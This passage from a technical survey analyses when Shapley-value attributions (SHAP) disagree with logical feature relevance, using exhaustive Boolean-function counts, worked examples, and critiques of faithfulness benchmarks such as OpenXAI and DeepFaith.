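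That argument is weaker than it looks, because the formulas are also harder than trained models in some ways. Random quotients and logarithms diverge near zero, which boosted trees, for example, never do. The argument also works in only one direction, since SHAP's near-perfect scores on the tabular models are little evidence of how it performs on models with stronger interactions.

The formulas limit each interaction to three features, which is probably more realistic for trees than for deep networks. Fumagalli and colleagues tested an estimator that treats all interactions among five or more features as zero. Its mean squared error was about one-seventh of OddSHAP's on the boosted trees for the Cancer data, but 35 times higher than OddSHAP's on DistilBERT, a language model.

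## Exhaustive counts on small Boolean functions

Most of the rates so far depend on which models the researchers chose, and some also depend on how accurately the explainer estimated its values. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva avoided both problems by computing exact Shapley values for every model of one simple kind.

A Boolean function takes features that are 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. Four features have 16 possible combinations of values, and a function can return either output for each, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 such functions. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, left out the two constant functions and explained the other 65,534 at all 16 inputs, for a total of 1,048,544 instances. They treated all inputs as equally likely, so marginal and conditional replacement agree, and an exact calculation needs only a table of the function's 16 outputs.

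### An irrelevant feature with the largest value

Marques-Silva and Huang compare Shapley values with a logical definition of feature relevance. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if holding them at the instance's values guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set; otherwise it is irrelevant.

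The main example is a decision tree that returns 1 when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of features 2, 3 and 4 is 1. At the instance (0,0,0,0), the output is 0. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 keeps the output at 0 whatever the value of feature 1, so {2,3,4} is sufficient. It is also minimal, because if any of the three were left free, changing it to 1 while feature 1 is 0 would change the output to 1. No other minimal sufficient set exists, so feature 1 is irrelevant to this prediction.

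The switch nevertheless gets the largest Shapley value. This is how the average output changes when feature 1 joins the features already fixed:

| Already fixed | Average output before | Average output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/16 | 3/8 | +3/16 |
| One sensor | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| Two sensors | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| All three sensors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four rows have equal weight, so the switch's Shapley value is 11/64, or 0.1719. Each sensor gets −0.1198. The switch's value is positive because an alarm that is switched on sounds more often than the average alarm, but this doesn't explain why this alarm is silent.

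This explanation also fails a test that doesn't involve relevance, with an R² over masks of −1.32. For example, with the sensors fixed and the switch removed, it predicts −0.17, but the correct average is 0.

### Rates per function and per instance

Marques-Silva and Huang count several ways in which Shapley values disagree with feature relevance. Here, one feature "outranks" another if its Shapley value has a larger absolute value.

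| Disagreement | Functions with at least one case | Published count of cases | Instances, by exact arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.67% | 781,696 | 570,432 (54.4%) |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 105,184 | 98,048 (9.4%) |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.90% | 43,008 | 57,728 (5.5%) |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all others | 1.90% | 1,664 | 1,664 (0.16%) |

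The published count of 781,696 equals 74.6% of the number of instances, but this is not a share of instances, because the count includes each irrelevant feature separately and one instance can have up to three. For six trained models, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, which first reported the count, also lists more such cases than instances. In the four-feature census, only 585,472 instances have an irrelevant feature. In 97% of these, at least one irrelevant feature has a non-zero value, so this row mostly reflects whether an instance has an irrelevant feature.

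The published counts in the next two rows also differ from those given by exact arithmetic, probably because rounding made tied values unequal or turned zeros into tiny non-zero numbers. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in 10.0% of instances by the published count and 9.4% by exact arithmetic. Rounding may also have slightly changed the function rates in those rows.

The rates per function are much higher because a single bad instance out of 16 is enough to count the whole function. They would also rise with the number of features, even if explanations got no worse. A function of ten Boolean features has 1,024 inputs. If 0.16% of its instances failed independently of one another, about 80% of such functions would have at least one failure. Someone reading an explanation of one prediction needs the rate per instance, while the rate per function is closer to what an auditor needs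 when checking whether a model has any bad explanations.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such disagreements occur for any number of features from four upwards, by constructing a function and an instance where an irrelevant feature has the largest value. The proofs are weak evidence of how often this happens. For four features, their lower bound on the number of functions where an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one is 1, compared with 40,448 in the census. As a share of all functions, the bound shrinks towards zero as features are added.

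The census avoids selecting models, but it gives heavy weight to functions with far more interaction between features than most fitted models seem to have. Only eight of the 65,534 functions are additive, and each of these copies or inverts a single feature. Functional ANOVA splits a function of four features into a constant and 15 other terms, four of which are main effects. Across all Boolean functions, the 15 terms have equal shares of the variance on average, so the main effects together average 4/15, or 27%. In the seven trained models for which Ferrere and colleagues used main effects alone, those effects account for at least 86% of the variance.

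### Six trained decision trees

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* also tests decision trees trained on six public datasets with Boolean features, several of them artificial logic problems. It computes exact Shapley values at every possible input. In the last column, "near the top" means among the two largest values for datasets with six features and the three largest for the others.

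| Dataset | Features | Instances | Irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | Outranking irrelevant feature near the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 64 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| mux6 | 6 | 64 | 59.4% | 0% |
| 3of9 | 9 | 512 | 56.6% | 30.9% |
| xd6 | 9 | 512 | 56.3% | 45.7% |
| mof3710 | 10 | 1,024 | 3.1% | 0% |
| par5+5 | 10 | 1,024 | 32.3% | 0% |

All six trees have at least one misordered instance, so the rate per model is 100%. The rate per instance is 31% overall (995 of 3,200) and ranges from 3% to 59%. The last column matters more to people who look only at the first few features. On mux6, most rankings put an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, but none puts an irrelevant feature in the top two. On xd6, irrelevant features take at least two of the top three places in 25.8% of instances.

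### Should an irrelevant feature get zero?

The case against Shapley values can be set out in four steps:

1. An attribution should measure how important a feature is to the prediction.
2. A feature is unimportant to a prediction exactly when it is logically irrelevant, so its attribution should be zero exactly then.
3. Exact Shapley values often break this rule.
4. Shapley values therefore mislead people about importance, and software that approximates them can't be trusted to do better.

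The census establishes step 3, so the dispute is about step 2. Marques-Silva and Huang defend step 2 partly by citing advocates of Shapley values, who promised in 2010 that a feature with no influence on a prediction would get a value of zero. They also appeal to Occam's razor, arguing that if a smaller set of features already guarantees the prediction, there is no reason to mention another feature.

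Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, add an argument from adversarial examples, which are changed inputs that alter a model's prediction. An adversarial example that changes as few features as possible never changes an irrelevant one. In the alarm example, tripping any one sensor changes the output, so flipping the switch as well would be unnecessary. This argument makes the logical standard easier to understand but isn't independent evidence for it, because a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction.

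The main reply is that Shapley values have a different purpose. They average over the whole input space and measure how the expected output changes as someone learns the features one by one. Shapley's conditions guarantee a value of zero only for a feature that never changes v(S), whichever features are already known. The alarm's switch changes v(S) for seven of the eight sets of known sensors. The exception is when all three sensors are known, which is the only case the logical definition covers.

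A result in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* supports this reply. Once a set of features guarantees the prediction, adding another feature contributes nothing, so non-zero Shapley values come entirely from sets that don't guarantee it. A non-zero value for an irrelevant feature is therefore accurate information about cases where some of the other features are still unknown. None of these papers tests whether readers interpret the value that way.

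Under the rule in step 2, irrelevant features should get zero and relevant features should not. This reply defends Shapley values only against the first requirement. Readers who take zero to mean "no effect", as in the clinical-trial analysis, can be wrong under any theory of importance.

*Explainability is Not a Game*, the revised version that *Communications of the ACM* published, has an example of both halves failing. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The model returns 1 for every honors student. For other students it returns 0 unless they study the arts, in which case it returns 7 for those from urban households and 4 for the rest. The instance is an honors student from an urban household who studies sciences. Honors status alone guarantees the prediction of 1, yet Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability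 by Feature Attribution*, give these Shapley values for the model:

| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value | Prediction if only this feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honors student | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Urban household | No | 0.083 | 1 |
| Field of study | No | −0.5 | 1 |

Honors status gets a value of zero because it raises the prediction from 0 to 1 for science students but lowers it for arts students, and these effects cancel. Using these values to predict the effect of changing one feature would give the wrong answer for all three features. The article acknowledges that the non-zero values do reflect how household and field determine which other number the model would return for a student without honors.

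Logical relevance is a poor guide to how well an explanation forecasts the model, though. Compare the earlier OR example with XOR, both with 0 and 1 equally likely as replacements:

| Function and instance | Shapley values | Agrees with relevance? | R² over masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR at (1,0) | 0.375 and −0.125 | No, the second feature is irrelevant | 0.82 |
| XOR at (1,1) | −0.25 and −0.25 | Yes, both features are relevant | 0.33 |

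The explanation that fails the logical test forecasts the masked outputs much better than the one that passes. An irrelevant feature receives a non-zero value in 54.4% of instances, but this is therefore not the rate at which explanations give bad forecasts.

### Responses and extensions

The dispute has been partly about how much these examples matter. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, and its authors recommend reading the public reviews. More recently, Létoffé and colleagues quote defenders of SHAP who acknowledge its limitations but point to its record in science, engineering and business, and to more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity can't establish rigor and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. Neither the defence nor the answer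 addresses step 2. In *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a conference talk from July 2026, Marques-Silva still called rigorous explanation with LIME or SHAP "a myth".

A more technical objection was that real models are rarely Boolean. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) responded in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* with a regression tree of two features. It returns 1 whenever the first feature is 1. Otherwise it returns −0.5 if the second feature is 0 and 1.5 if it is 1. At (1,1) the first feature alone guarantees the output, but its Shapley value is 0, while the second feature's is 0.25. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* repeats the result, with Shapley values of 0 and 0.5, for a Lipschitz continuous function, whose output can't change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The failures therefore don't depend on discrete outputs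 or sudden jumps.

With numerical outputs, however, relevance depends on a tolerance, the largest difference in output that counts as no change. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* sets the tolerance for its regression tree at 0.5, so a difference of exactly 0.5 counts as no change. This makes the second feature relevant after all, because keeping it at 1 limits the output to 1 or 1.5 and so guarantees the prediction on its own. The example works as intended only with a tolerance below 0.5.

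### Corrected SHAP scores

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* doubted that a new definition could both respect relevance and stay fast to compute. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* then put the blame on the value function instead of on Shapley's formula, and Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, argue explicitly that Shapley values still have a place in explanation. Their corrected scores are the Shapley values of a different value function:

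v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

A feature's score is then the share of orders in which adding it first makes the set sufficient. The score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the alarm example, the switch gets 0 and each sensor gets 1/3. In the college example, honors status gets 1 and the other features get 0.

The correction changes what the scores measure, but they are still an additive explanation, and their value function can have strong interactions of its own. For the alarm, it takes three quiet sensors to guarantee silence, but the scores for two add up to 2/3 of a guarantee. The scores' R² over masks is −0.90, even against the new value function.

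The corrected score also discards information about probability. Suppose a model returns 1 if its first feature is 1 and its second, which has 1,000 equally likely values, is not 7. At the instance (1,3), the prediction is guaranteed only when both features are fixed, so each gets a corrected score of 0.5. But changing the first feature always alters the prediction, while giving the second a random new value alters it only about once in a thousand times. The ordinary Shapley values, 0.49975 and 0.00075, reflect that difference. In the regression tree, the corrected scores jump from 1 and 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 when the tolerance reaches 0.5.

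*Towards trustable SHAP scores* also offers a compromise, sSHAP, which keeps the SHAP software but explains the probability that the prediction stays the same. On six small decision trees with more than two classes, SHAP produced 43 misorderings over 112 instances, and sSHAP none. For a Boolean function, however, that probability is either v(S) or 1 − v(S), so the exact values keep their size and at most change sign, and every count in the four-feature census would stay the same.

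For one class of logical circuits, ordinary Shapley values can be computed exactly and efficiently, but computing the corrected scores exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the circuits grow. The program nuSHAP therefore estimates the corrected scores, and for complex models it checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on ten tabular datasets and the MNIST digits. Their measure of agreement runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top-ranked features. Average agreement was 0.84 on iris, which has only four features, and about 0.7 on mux6. It was below 0.6 on every other dataset and 0 on MNIST. They conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated. Since the programs measure different quantities, low agreement doesn't show that either is wrong.

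Checking sufficiency on a sample can also introduce a new error by giving credit to features the model ignores. A set of features counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the instance on those features has the same prediction. Suppose the model ignores a column of unique customer numbers. No other row matches the instance on that column, so the customer number alone still counts as sufficient and gets credit for the prediction.

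## Scoring explanations by changing the input

A model trained on real data usually has no formula that gives the true contributions, and it has too many possible inputs to tabulate as Marques-Silva and Huang did. Researchers instead change the input, run the model again, and compare the change in output with what the explanation implies.

Write Δ(I) for the drop in output when the features in a set I are removed from the instance. An additive explanation forecasts this drop as the sum of the attributions in I. Sarpong and Commey and Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, collect most of the scores in use, and *OpenXAI* adds the two prediction gaps:

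| Score | Formula | What earns a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | correlation between Σ φᵢ (over i in I) and Δ(I), across many sets I | bigger sums where the output drops more |
| Faithfulness estimate | the same idea, usually with features removed one at a time | bigger attributions for features that matter more alone |
| Infidelity | average of [Σ φᵢ − Δ(I)]² | accurate forecasts of the drop (lower is better) |
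| Deletion | area under the output curve as features are removed, largest attribution first | a fast fall |
| Insertion | area under the curve as features are added to a baseline, largest first | a fast rise |
| Comprehensiveness | f(x) − f(x without the top k features) | a large drop |
| Sufficiency | f(x) − f(only the top k features) | a small drop |
| Prediction gap, important features (PGI) | average of \|f(x) − f(x′)\|, where x′ has noise added to the top k features | a large change |
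| Prediction gap, unimportant features (PGU) | the same, with noise added to all the other features | a small change |
| Remove and retrain (ROAR) | loss of accuracy after masking the top k% of features and training a new model | a larger loss than random masking causes |

The first three scores use the attributions' values, while the rest use only the order of the features. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that this order usually comes from absolute values. When it does, reversing the sign of every attribution leaves the score unchanged, so these scores can't detect wrong signs.

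The general formula for infidelity multiplies each attribution by the change in that feature, which suits slopes but not the Shapley values that SHAP estimates. For example, if f = 3x, x = 2 and the baseline is 0, removing the feature lowers the output by 6. The slope is 3, so the formula correctly gives a drop of 2 × 3 = 6. The Shapley value is already 6, so the formula gives 2 × 6 = 12. The version in the table avoids this error by adding up the attributions of the removed features.

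Retraining the model, as ROAR does, takes the most compute of these tests, and it measures how much information the data lose when features are masked. That matches what the original model relies on only if no other feature carries the same information. Suppose a dataset lists income in both dollars and euros, and the model uses only the dollar column. An explanation that credits the dollar column is right, but a model retrained with that column masked is just as accurate because it can use the euro column.

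### What the scores detect in AND and XOR

Infidelity and deletion give very different verdicts on AND and XOR at (1,1) with baseline (0,0). These are the infidelity values when all four sets of removed features are equally likely:

| Explanation | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Zero for every feature | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Best additive explanation | 0.083 | 0.333 |

For AND, the Shapley values are much better than an explanation of zeros and fairly close to the best possible. For XOR they are zeros, and score accordingly. Infidelity therefore detects both failures and shows that XOR is the worse one. It also separates two causes. The last row is the loss that no additive explanation can avoid, and the rest of SHAP's error comes from requiring the attributions to sum to the prediction. The best attributions are 2/3 each for AND and −1/3 each for XOR, and neither pair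 has the right sum. (For SHAP, this version of infidelity divided by the variance of the masked outputs is 1 − R² over masks.)

Deletion does not detect the failure on AND or the one on XOR. Removing the two features one at a time, in either order, gives outputs of 1, 0 and 0 for AND and 0, 1 and 0 for XOR, so for each function every possible explanation gets the same score. Deletion can detect an interaction only when the interaction makes the explanation rank features in the wrong order.

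A SHAP ranking can be the best possible for insertion but not for deletion, even with the same model and baseline. For f = x₁x₂ + 0.6x₃ at (1,1,1) with baseline 0, the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so x₃ ranks first, although removing x₁ lowers the output by 1 and removing x₃ lowers it by only 0.6. Deleting features in SHAP's order gives outputs of 1.6, 1, 0 and 0. Deleting x₁ first and then x₃ gives 1.6, 0.6, 0 and 0, which is better because the output falls faster. For insertion, adding x₃ first gives 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.6, and no other order has a larger area under the curve.

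Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can mislead in a similar way. With k = 1, removing either feature of AND lowers the output from 1 to 0, so comprehensiveness is perfect. Keeping only one feature also gives 0, so sufficiency is as bad as possible. For OR, removing one feature changes nothing and keeping only one still gives 1, so comprehensiveness is as bad as possible and sufficiency is perfect. Both models have Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 and the same R² over masks. Their comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores differ because the models respond differently to removing a feature, regardless of which feature the explanation ranks first.

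Faithfulness correlation is 0.82 for AND but undefined for XOR, because the Shapley forecasts for XOR never vary. A benchmark that averaged only the defined scores would exclude the worst explanations.

### A check that SHAP always passes

Some evaluations also check whether the attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods with this property built in pass trivially. SHAP is one such method. For XOR, the Shapley values sum to 0, which is the difference between the outputs at (1,1) and (0,0).

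KernelSHAP passes this check even when its estimates are badly wrong, because it forces them to add up to the correct total. In the earlier example, sampling two subsets gave all the credit for AND to a feature with no effect, but the total was still correct at 1. The check can expose a programming error or a method such as LIME, whose coefficients need not add up, but it can't show whether SHAP's additive form has misled anyone.

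### OpenXAI: additive models that SHAP appears to fail on

*OpenXAI* tested SHAP, LIME and four gradient-based methods on eight datasets, seven real and one synthetic. For each dataset it trained a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers, then scored explanations of up to 1,000 test instances. It computed PGI and PGU from 100 noisy copies of each instance, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on features scaled from 0 to 1, and averaged the results over all values of k.

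These are some of the PGI scores. "Gradient" means the model's slope along each feature:

| Dataset | Model | Random attributions | SHAP | LIME | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home loans) | Logistic regression | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Adult Income | Logistic regression | 0.043 | 0.062 | 0.126 | 0.124 |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
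| Pima diabetes | Logistic regression | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Pima diabetes | Neural network | 0.034 | 0.056 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Framingham heart | Logistic regression | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Framingham heart | Neural network | 0.047 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.089 |

On HELOC, SHAP barely beats random numbers for logistic regression, which should be one of the easiest models for an additive explanation because it is additive in log-odds. On Pima and Framingham, SHAP's score is about a quarter of the way from random to gradient for logistic regression, but more than halfway for the neural network, which can contain interactions. If PGI measured what the additive form loses, SHAP should score closer to gradient for logistic regression than for the neural network.

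The more likely explanation is that PGI, like the one-step test of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, measures slopes, because it adds the same small amount of noise to each feature it perturbs. In the additive model 3x₁ + x₂ at (0.1, 0.9) with baseline 0, SHAP correctly attributes 0.3 to x₁ and 0.9 to x₂, so it ranks x₂ first, while the gradient ranks x₁ first. Noise in x₁ moves the output three times as far as the same noise in x₂, so with k = 1 SHAP gets a third of the gradient's score. LIME has a further advantage in *OpenXAI* because it fits its linear function to variants drawn with the same standard deviation as PGI's noise, 0.1.

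The benchmark's other scores support this reading. For logistic regression, *OpenXAI* treats the model's coefficients as the true explanation of every instance. On HELOC, SHAP's rank correlation with these coefficients is 0.291, the same as for a method that multiplies each slope by the feature's value. In a linear model with baseline 0, that product is the Shapley value. The two methods' scores on every other measure for that dataset are also nearly identical. SHAP appears to have computed Shapley values correctly, but the benchmark compared them with the coefficients.

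*Rule of Thumb* (2026) criticises the benchmark on similar grounds. It reports that, in a rerun of the code on the COMPAS data, LIME and the gradient methods gave the same importances regardless of the feature values. Such explanations score best in *OpenXAI*, but they can't explain why one defendant's prediction differs from another's.

*OpenXAI* reports averages and no failure rate, but its results allow a rough check on signs. It measures the share of an explanation's top features that are also top features by coefficient, and the share that also have the right sign. For SHAP, both figures are 0.195 on HELOC, and they are 0.363 and 0.362 on Adult Income. So when a feature was among the top features by both SHAP and coefficient, its sign was almost always right. For random attributions, the second figure is about half the first.

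### Thirty-two datasets and two opposite rankings

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, trained logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost on each of 32 classification datasets from TabArena, a curated collection. They explained up to five instances per class that all three models classified correctly, and up to five that all three got wrong. The explainers were LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in output.

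Two of their five scores concern faithfulness. One is the faithfulness estimate, which runs from −1 to 1. The other is selectivity, a form of deletion in which lower is better. Pereira and colleagues group the results into ten bands by the models' F1-score, a measure of predictive performance. For the correctly classified instances, the band averages were:

| Explainer | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) |
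|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.63 |

KernelSHAP scores better than LIME on the faithfulness estimate in all ten bands, but worse on selectivity in eight of them. The selectivity differences are small, at most 0.033, so this metric hardly seems to separate the two methods, though a study that used only selectivity would still have ranked LIME ahead.

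Pereira and colleagues note that the faithfulness estimate follows nearly the same procedure as feature ablation, so the test comes close to comparing the method with itself. Feature ablation's high scores are therefore not evidence that it explains the models best. For AND, it gives each feature a score of 1. This is the correct effect of removing either feature alone, but it implies that removing both would lower the output by 2, when the actual drop is 1.

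Interactions are only one possible reason for KernelSHAP's middling scores. Pereira and colleagues gave it 200 masked inputs per explanation, while their datasets average 93 features and the largest has 1,776. Two hundred observations can't determine 1,776 attributions, so some of the shortfall is probably estimation error.

The study reports minimum, mean and maximum scores, but no failure rate. The lowest faithfulness estimate in its tables is 0.015 for KernelSHAP and −0.635 for LIME. A negative value means that features with larger attributions tended to matter less. If only negative values count as failures, which is a weak standard, LIME sometimes failed and KernelSHAP did not. Pereira and colleagues blame LIME's failures on its sensitivity to neighbourhood width, which they fixed at 0.1 for every dataset.

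### DeepFaith: ten scores, twelve tasks and an average rank

Guo and colleagues compared explainers on twelve tasks, six with images, four with text and two with tabular data. They ranked every method on ten faithfulness scores and averaged the ranks. Their own explainer, DeepFaith, is a neural network trained to output attributions directly. It came first or tied for first on all twelve tasks.

Its success is unsurprising, because Guo and colleagues trained it to maximise the correlation between summed attributions and the effects of removing features, and four of the ten scores measure that correlation. They also filtered its training examples with all ten scores. LIME and KernelSHAP had only ten samples per explanation. KernelSHAP's average rank was 8.9 out of 9 on classifying wholesale customers and 3.9 on predicting age group from health data. These ranks are weak evidence of how KernelSHAP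 would perform with enough samples.

An average rank also doesn't show how good the best method is. DeepFaith had the best rank for one image classifier, but its faithfulness correlation there was 0.026, compared with 0.788 on the health data. A practitioner who saw only the ranks would have no reason to trust the explanations for the health data more than those for the image classifier.

Scores also depend heavily on how a metric is implemented. Guo and colleagues define faithfulness correlation and their version of infidelity as the same correlation, except that the first uses all subsets of features and the second uses a random sample of them. The two should therefore nearly agree, but on the health data DeepFaith scored 0.788 on one and 0.238 on the other. The paper doesn't specify how to measure correlation or change in either formula, and different choices could explain the gap.

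Guo and colleagues also give a theorem that one explanation can be optimal on all ten scores. It assumes that some list of non-negative attributions can be summed to rank every set of features correctly by effect. XOR violates this assumption because removing both features changes the output less than removing one, but the attributions for both can't sum to less than the attribution for one. The theorem doesn't cover models whose interactions reverse the order in this way, which is where additive explanations are most in doubt.

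### Scores that count failures

A few tests score each case as a pass or a fail, so their results are rates. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) changes the features with the largest and smallest attributions by the same amount. Its faithfulness score is the share of test inputs on which changing the top feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom one.

The SHAP explanation of x₁x₂ + 0.6x₃ fails this test, because removing the top-ranked feature, x₃, lowers the output by 0.6, while removing x₁ or x₂ lowers it by 1. The explanation of the alarm in the four-feature census also fails, because it ranks the irrelevant switch above the sensors.

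The test is easy to pass when there are many features, because the lowest-ranked one often has almost no effect on the output. Ignoring ties, random attributions would pass about half the time, so a score of 0.5 is chance level. Studies also need a rule for ties. In AND, for example, both features move the output equally, so whether the explanation fails depends on that rule.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an explanation predicts what the model will do after an edit to its input. Language models, some with access to tools such as SHAP, write the explanations. In the main benchmark, they explain three agents trained to play Crafter, a survival game. An evaluator, also a language model, reads each explanation and proposes five edits to the game state, using the explanation to predict the agent's action after each edit. The researchers then run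 the agent on each edited state and count the correct predictions.

Across 41 scenarios, 17% of the predictions were right when a language model only wrote up the output of its tools, and 46% were right when the model first tested its claims by querying the agent. Kim and colleagues caution that 46% is not the share of true statements, because each explanation gets different tests and some tests are easier than others.

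They also applied the idea to boosted-tree classifiers for the Pima, German Credit and COMPAS data. Here the explanation had to predict whether an edit would raise or lower the predicted probability, so guessing would be right half the time. Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each dataset, retrained the models and repeated the test:

| Source of the explanation | Original models | Retrained without the top feature |
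|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of standard explanation tools | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Language model without tools | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Language model with tools | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Language model with tools that tests its claims | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The language model without tools did best on the original classifiers, although it had never queried them. Its training data presumably linked high glucose to diabetes, and the classifiers had learned the same link. A high score can reflect general knowledge of the task. The drop after retraining supports this, though its size is uncertain because the paper's table gives 0.60 and its text 0.68. With 12 questions per dataset, the smaller differences mean little.

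None of these figures is a failure rate for SHAP alone, but the same test would work for a plain list of attributions. An evaluator could subtract the attributions of the edited features, forecast the new class and check it against the model's output. The test would not detect errors that don't change the forecast class. In the earlier log-odds example, the forecast from SHAP with one feature missing was 18 percentage points too high, but the class would still be right because the forecast and true probabilities were both below 0.5.

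### How far the scores agree

Scores can conflict sharply within a single benchmark. In *OpenXAI*, SHAP ties for the best PGI on the German Credit logistic regression, but its rank correlation with the model's coefficients is −0.001. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues, which found that several popular scores correlated only weakly in how they ranked methods, and that the method one score ranked first was often last on another.

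Some groups of scores agree more closely. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that scores that remove pixels step by step tend to rank methods much as correlation-based scores do. How much the scores disagree depends heavily on the explanation method being tested. For example, occlusion, which removes one patch of an image at a time, aligned closely with a score that also removes regions. Feature ablation had the same advantage in the tabular study. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* warns that using only a few scores, which may work in similar ways, can bias the choice of method.

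Using more scores therefore does not guarantee a fairer result. If four out of ten are variants of one correlation, as in the DeepFaith comparison, averaging all ten counts that correlation four times.

To compare scores, *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposed measuring each score's "diagnosticity", the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. It is hard to know which explanation is more faithful without already having a trusted score, so the paper uses pairs in which one is very likely to be better. This can expose a useless score, but it helps less in choosing between two reasonable explanations.

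*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the disagreement may have no single right answer. It rewrites eight criteria in a common form and concludes that "faithfulness" is an incompletely specified relation between a model and an explanation, with each criterion filling in the missing details differently. This seems right for the cases above. SHAP's explanation of 3x₁ + x₂ gives the right effect for removing features but the wrong one for changing them slightly, and no further experiment would show which effect a user should care about.

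Choosing a score is easier when the concern is that an explanation leaves out interactions, because the score then has to remove several features together and use the attributions' numerical values. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation can do both. Scores that remove one feature at a time can't test whether effects are additive, and scores based on order miss any error that doesn't change the ranking.

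### Inputs that never occur and baselines that change the winner

Every score in the table except ROAR depends on how the model responds to altered inputs, which may look nothing like its training data. Suppose two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1. One model returns x₁, and another returns x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂)². They give identical predictions on all real data, and at (1,1) with baseline (0,0) both have Shapley values of 1 and 0. The infidelity is 0 for the first model and 12.5 for the second. All of that error comes from the inputs (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur, so it doesn't affect someone who relies on the explanation and uses the model only on real cases.

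The opposite mistake is to rate a misleading explanation as faithful. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained models to discriminate on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP use. The resulting explanations do not show the discrimination. A score computed on the same kind of artificial inputs could still rate them as faithful, because they correctly describe the model's behaviour on those inputs.

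When an image classifier's confidence drops sharply after some pixels turn gray, the cause may be the loss of important pixels or the strangeness of a partly gray image. Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR because of this problem. It retrains the classifier on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Sarpong and Commey also mention generative models that fill in plausible values, but someone then has to validate the generative model. Filling in values that depend on the kept features also changes what the test measures, as conditional replacement does for SHAP.

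The baseline can decide which explainer wins, even for an additive model. Take 3x₁ + x₂ at (1,2). With a baseline of (0,0), the Shapley values are 3 and 2. With (0.9, 0), they are 0.3 and 2. Both explanations are exact for their own baseline. These are the deletion curves:

| Feature removed first | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0.9, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5, 2, 0 | 5, 4.7, 2.7 |
| x₂ | 5, 3, 0 | 5, 3, 2.7 |

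Removing x₁ first is better under the first baseline and worse under the second. The explanation that shares its baseline with the test scores better. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that this problem is general, and that the ranking of methods by deletion and insertion is highly sensitive to the baseline. The baseline can affect the attributions themselves just as much. Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up slopes along a path from the baseline to the instance. Sarpong and Commey cite a case in which switching its baseline from zero to an average reversed the signs of most attributions for the same model and input.

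To measure how much accuracy an explanation loses by being additive, the explanation and the test should use the same baseline. A benchmark that applies one fixed baseline to every explainer favours the explainers that use that baseline.

### A checklist for reporting

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that any study using additive attributions should report. Three define the question: the model and the exact output explained, what counts as a feature, and the baseline. Four describe the method: how it replaces missing features, how it samples subsets or orders, which mathematical conditions it satisfies, and its sample size and random seeds. The last three concern evidence: whether attributions change when the model's weights or the training labels are randomised, at least one faithfulness score and one stability score, and the known failure modes that apply.

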